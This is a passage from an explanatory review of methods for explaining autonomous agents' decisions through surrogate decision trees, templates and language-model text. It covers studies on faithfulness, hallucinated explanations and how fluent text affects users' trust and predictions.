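Every item is correct, but few readers would read to the end. The engineer can be in only one room at a time, so "the engineer is in room (0, 2)" would cover all thirteen rooms in the longest entry. A template can simplify the entry this way only if a programmer has built in the rule.

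### Conditions that the decision doesn't need

A template sentence can also be true but misleading. The cart-pole sentence suggests that the robot pushed left partly because the pole was not leaning left, but the lean made no difference. When the pole is swinging left that fast, the tree pushes left at any angle.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found such unneeded conditions in trees from many learning programs, in textbook examples, and even in provably optimal trees. They also proved that there is no limit to how much longer a path can be than the explanation needs to be. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) finds an unneeded condition in one of the three paths of a textbook tree that, like the cart-pole tree, has two tests and three leaves.

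A program can remove unnecessary conditions by dropping one at a time. If every leaf that can be reached under the remaining conditions gives the same action, the program leaves the dropped condition out. Izza and colleagues give several algorithms for this, all of which take negligible time in practice.

For the delivery robot, this procedure removes the obstacle from the sentence, because once the battery is at 5 per cent, the robot drives to the charger whether or not anything is in the way. The shorter sentence, "The robot drove to the charger because the battery was at or below 5 per cent", gives the real reason for the decision but omits the fact that would alarm an inspector. A safety report should therefore also mention important features that the tree did not use, for example by adding "although an obstacle was 0.4 metres away".

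### Sentences for a survey vessel

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, proposed a system that tells the operators of an underwater vehicle why it has changed its behaviour. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, describe a fuller version and a trial with two surface vessels. The vessels' own software chooses what to do, so the tree is only a surrogate. The system works as follows:

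1. A program records five quantities, such as the current objective and whether the vessel has found an obstacle.
2. A tree with at most 15 leaves uses them to predict which of six behaviours the vessel is carrying out, such as surveying or avoiding an obstacle.
3. Another program calculates how much each quantity contributed to the prediction, using Shapley values.
4. The system stores the vessel, the behaviour, the cause and the time, and a rule-based program called SimpleNLG turns this record into a grammatical sentence.

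The tree learned from ten simulated missions and predicted the behaviour correctly about 90 per cent of the time. In the trial on the Charles River in Boston, it was right for 99 per cent of 1,331 recorded states. The trial may have been easier than the simulation because the vessels never had to hold their position, which the tree had sometimes confused with other behaviours.

Both figures measure the tree's predictions, not the sentences. Gavriilidis and colleagues evaluated the explanations only informally and left a proper study with operators to future work. They show four explanations from one mission, one of which is false. The vessel had already begun its survey, but the quantity that describes its progress led the tree to a wrong prediction. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the five quantities leave out part of the control software's internal state.

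### A language model instead of a template

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, replaced the template with GPT-4, and their 2025 paper tests the method more thoroughly. It has four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate tree to the policy's decisions. The 2025 version uses DAGGER.
2. Find the path for the state in question and turn each condition into a short statement.
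3. Write a prompt that contains a description of the task, an account of what the path means, three example explanations by a human expert, and the path and action to explain.
4. Ask the language model for an explanation.

For the path with 32 conditions, the expert's two-sentence example says that the engineer moves east because there is rubble in room (2, 2), and that it is probably going there to remove the rubble. The language model learns from such examples to pick out a few conditions and suggest a purpose.

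In the 2023 version, users could also ask follow-up questions. One user asked why the medic had ignored a victim in room (2, 2). The model's answer was that the victim was not on the decision path, so the medic had either not observed the victim or not taken them into account. This is a fair reading of the surrogate tree, since a feature that isn't on the path can't have changed the tree's choice, but it doesn't show that the original policy ignored the victim.

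What-if questions are harder because their answers may depend on other branches of the tree that are not in the prompt. A language model given only the path must guess, whereas a program can find the exact answer by running the changed state through the tree.

Five people tried the follow-up questions on four decisions each. They mostly found the questions unnecessary when the agents behaved as expected, and helpful when the agents explored every room before rescuing anyone.

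### Which explanations people preferred, and which helped them

In the main 2023 study, 32 people each saw ten decisions and chose the more helpful of two explanations. They preferred the language model's text to a template but did not prefer a human expert's text to the language model's.

The 2025 study also tested prediction. Its participants, 29 university students, watched an animation of an agent, predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. In a separate task, they compared explanations in pairs. These included a template, an expert's text, and text that the language model wrote from a sample of the policy's past decisions rather than from a path.

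| Path-based text compared with | Predicting the next move | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Better (odds ratio 14.2) | – |
| Text from sample decisions | Better (odds ratio 18.1) | No clear difference |
| Template | Better (odds ratio 4.0) | Path-based text |
| Human expert's text | No clear difference | Expert's text |

The odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. If people were right half the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 14.2 would raise that to 93 per cent. (The figures follow the paper's appendix, because the main text attaches them to different comparisons.)

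The first row probably overstates the benefit, because participants always predicted without an explanation first and then predicted again for the same situation with one. The instructions also told them to base their second prediction on the explanation, so the test partly measures whether they could apply what they had read. The comparisons between different texts don't have this order problem.

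Participants liked the text from sample decisions about as much as the path-based text, even though they predicted the agent much less accurately with it. In interviews, some recognised that this text didn't fit the agent's strategy. They still rated it at least as highly as the path-based text, because it could have been true of a different agent.

Zhang and colleagues also had an expert check the explanations for accuracy. They used policies with hand-written rules so that they knew each agent's real strategy. Some moves were consistent with both exploring and rescuing victims. Without a decision path, the language model described the agent as rescuing. When the agent was in fact exploring, explanations based on the path named the right strategy in 90 per cent of these ambiguous cases, while those based on sample decisions or the current state alone never did. The path also greatly reduced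 the number of invented facts (hallucinations) but did not eliminate them.

The students had to mark any false statements they noticed. Their marks had no significant relation to the real errors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations, but the data are too imprecise to show this. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 0.3 to 10, so the students may have been anything from unable to spot errors to quite good at it.

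### One policy as a tree, text and code

A language model's explanation covers one decision. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) tested whether words explain a whole policy better than the tree itself. The study first appeared in a preprint, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022).

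The researchers recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each person received the car's policy in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with indentation, or program code. To vary first impressions, the researchers first showed some people a video of the car reaching the finish line and others a video of it crashing under the same policy. The two videos and four formats made eight groups.

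All four formats described the same small tree. The preprint gives a maximum depth of four for such trees, but this counts levels of nodes, including the leaves. The form had room for 15 nodes (seven tests and eight leaves), so no path has more than three tests. The preprint attributes the plain paragraph to a collection of human-written descriptions, while the published version of the paper attributes it to a template.

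Participants watched four short clips and chose what the car would do next from five options. They then did the same again with the explanation in front of them, and rated their confidence each time from 0.2 to 1. The researchers combined these answers into a score:

score = Σ (confidence × result, with explanation) − Σ (confidence × result, without)

The result is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.6 and then correctly with a confidence of 0.8 would gain 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points on that clip.

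People with the tree diagram got about 1.1 more of the four clips right than those with the plain paragraph, and about 1.3 more than those with the simplified text. On the combined score, which can range from −8 to 8, people with the simplified text scored 2.5 points lower than those with the tree and 1.4 points lower than those with the code.

The ratings showed the opposite pattern, with participants considering the simplified text more useful than either the tree or the code. This evidence is narrower than the general preference for language over trees that Tambwekar and Gombolay describe in their summary. For ease of use, they report only that the tree and both texts did better than the code. Format had no significant effect on trust. The video of the successful drive improved participants' attitude to the system but not their predictions.

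Experience with computer science also mattered, and only 46 of the 231 participants had any. According to the preprint, people with little experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree. The published version reports only that their relative scores improved. So the tree's overall advantage may not apply to people without a technical background.

These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that fluent text helped readers more than a template did. Their readers had to understand one decision with a long path, whereas the highway study covered a whole policy with eight leaves. Neither study compared a language model's text with a tree diagram.

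### Three places where errors can enter

When a language model explains a neural network through a surrogate tree, the explanation is the last of three copies:

| Copy | What can go wrong | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Network to tree | The tree chooses another action, or the same one for other reasons | Compare their actions, including after changes to single features |
| Tree to path | A shortened path omits something that mattered | Check the shortened path against the whole tree |
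| Path to prose | The text omits, invents or misinterprets something | Trace each stated fact to the path, and test any predictions against later behaviour |

A tree that copies the robot's policy can misrepresent it, a problem that doesn't arise if the tree itself controls the robot. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, the trees matched the original policies in 75 to 100 per cent of decisions. Their system explains a decision only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. This prevents it from explaining something the agent didn't do, but for the least accurate tree, it leaves one decision in four unexplained. Those may be the unusual decisions that people most want to ask about.

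A tree and a network can choose the same action for different reasons. A cart-pole network might push left because the cart is near the edge of the track, while the tree pushes left because of the pole's swing. Moving the cart to the centre would reveal the difference, because only the network's action would change.

Small disagreements between a controller and its surrogate can also build up as the robot moves. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, deal with this by comparing the movements the two produce as well as their individual outputs. Their surrogate is a set of if-then rules with gradual boundaries instead of a tree, and a language model turns the rules into a report. They tested the reports on simulated users rather than people.

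The second copy is exact if the program lists the tests on the path. Errors arise when it gives a shorter explanation. In the false explanation for the survey vessel, the tree had used three quantities, but the Shapley values attributed the decision entirely to one of them, the current objective. Gavriilidis and colleagues could have read the three quantities directly from the tree. They used Shapley values to show that the system would also work with a neural network as the surrogate.

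If a template produces the third copy, its wording needs checking only once, but a language model can make a new mistake every time. A program can easily catch some of these mistakes. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), which deals with education data, requires every number in the text to appear in the underlying calculation and every cited feature to have its correct value. It separately checks whether those features are the influential ones and whether the recommended action is right. For the rescue mission, a similar program could reject a text that puts rubble in room (3, 1).

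Another test is whether a reader can use the text to work out what the model does. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) had one language model describe the differences between two classifiers. A second language model received the description and the first classifier's answers, and had to infer the second classifier's answers. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of cases, the second model was right up to 80 per cent of the time. That is not impressive, because copying the first tree's answers would be right 75 to 80 per cent of the time. When the describing model also received the structure of the trees, accuracy rose to 90 per cent, which suggests that a language model should be given the tree as well as examples of its behaviour.

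Errors from all three copies accumulate. For the exploring agents in the rescue mission, the trees matched the policy in about 85 per cent of decisions. When the agent was heading for a distant room, the path-based explanations gave the correct strategy in 90 per cent of cases, but the exact destination in only 25 per cent. If the trees matched equally often in those situations, about 21 per cent of such decisions (0.85 × 0.25) would have an explanation with the right destination.

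### Why a path doesn't contain an intention

The stated destination is often wrong because a path contains only the current conditions and the current action. "The engineer is going to room (2, 2) to remove the rubble" is a claim about the next several actions, and the same path can fit more than one such claim. For example, the path with 32 conditions refers to rubble in both (2, 2) and (3, 4), and a move east brings the engineer closer to both.

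Even the strategy behind a path can be unclear. The expert who explained this path did not know which policy had produced it, and wrote that the engineer was mainly looking for rubble. Zhang and colleagues list the example under the policy that explores all the rooms first. The agents may have finished exploring by then, or the label may be a misprint, but we can't tell which from the path.

Explaining an action by its purpose can mislead the reader, even for the two-test cart-pole tree. The explanation "the robot pushes left to stop the pole from falling to the left" is true of leaf A when the pole is falling. But the tree also pushes left when a left-leaning pole is already swinging back, and the push then speeds up the swing. The template sentence, "because the angle was at or below -0.014 radians", is correct in both cases.

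People still have good reason to want to know an agent's intentions, because intentions help them predict what it will do next. This is probably why the path-based text was more useful than the template. The path-based text stops helping when the agent is about to reach its current goal, since the path rarely contains anything about the next one. In such cases, a language model that had written a path-based explanation correctly predicted the next action 40 per cent of the time for agents that rescued victims as they found them. When the model was given sample decisions instead of a path, it was correct 75 per cent of the time.

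A developer can test a stated intention by letting the simulation run on to see whether the simulated engineer goes to room (2, 2). A stronger test is to remove the rubble from that room and see whether the engineer still moves east. Until someone has done this, "may be heading for" is better justified than "is heading for".

### Trust without better predictions

Readers usually can't see the decision path or the network, so they judge an explanation by whether it sounds plausible. A language model is good at producing plausible reasons, whether or not the robot acted on them.

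Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained the decisions of various AI systems, with and without text written by a language model. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. The effect was largest for those who knew least about such charts. Part of the increase in trust seemed to come from people feeling that they understood. But the researchers did not test whether people understood the systems any better, so a fluent but false text might have had the same effect.

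In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. Because the researchers knew which answers were correct, they could separate good reliance from bad. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both its right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

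For a robot, the natural source to check an explanation against is the decision path. An interface could show the path under the explanation and link each statement to the test it came from, so that readers could easily spot a stated purpose that no test supports. None of these studies examined whether this would make people more careful.
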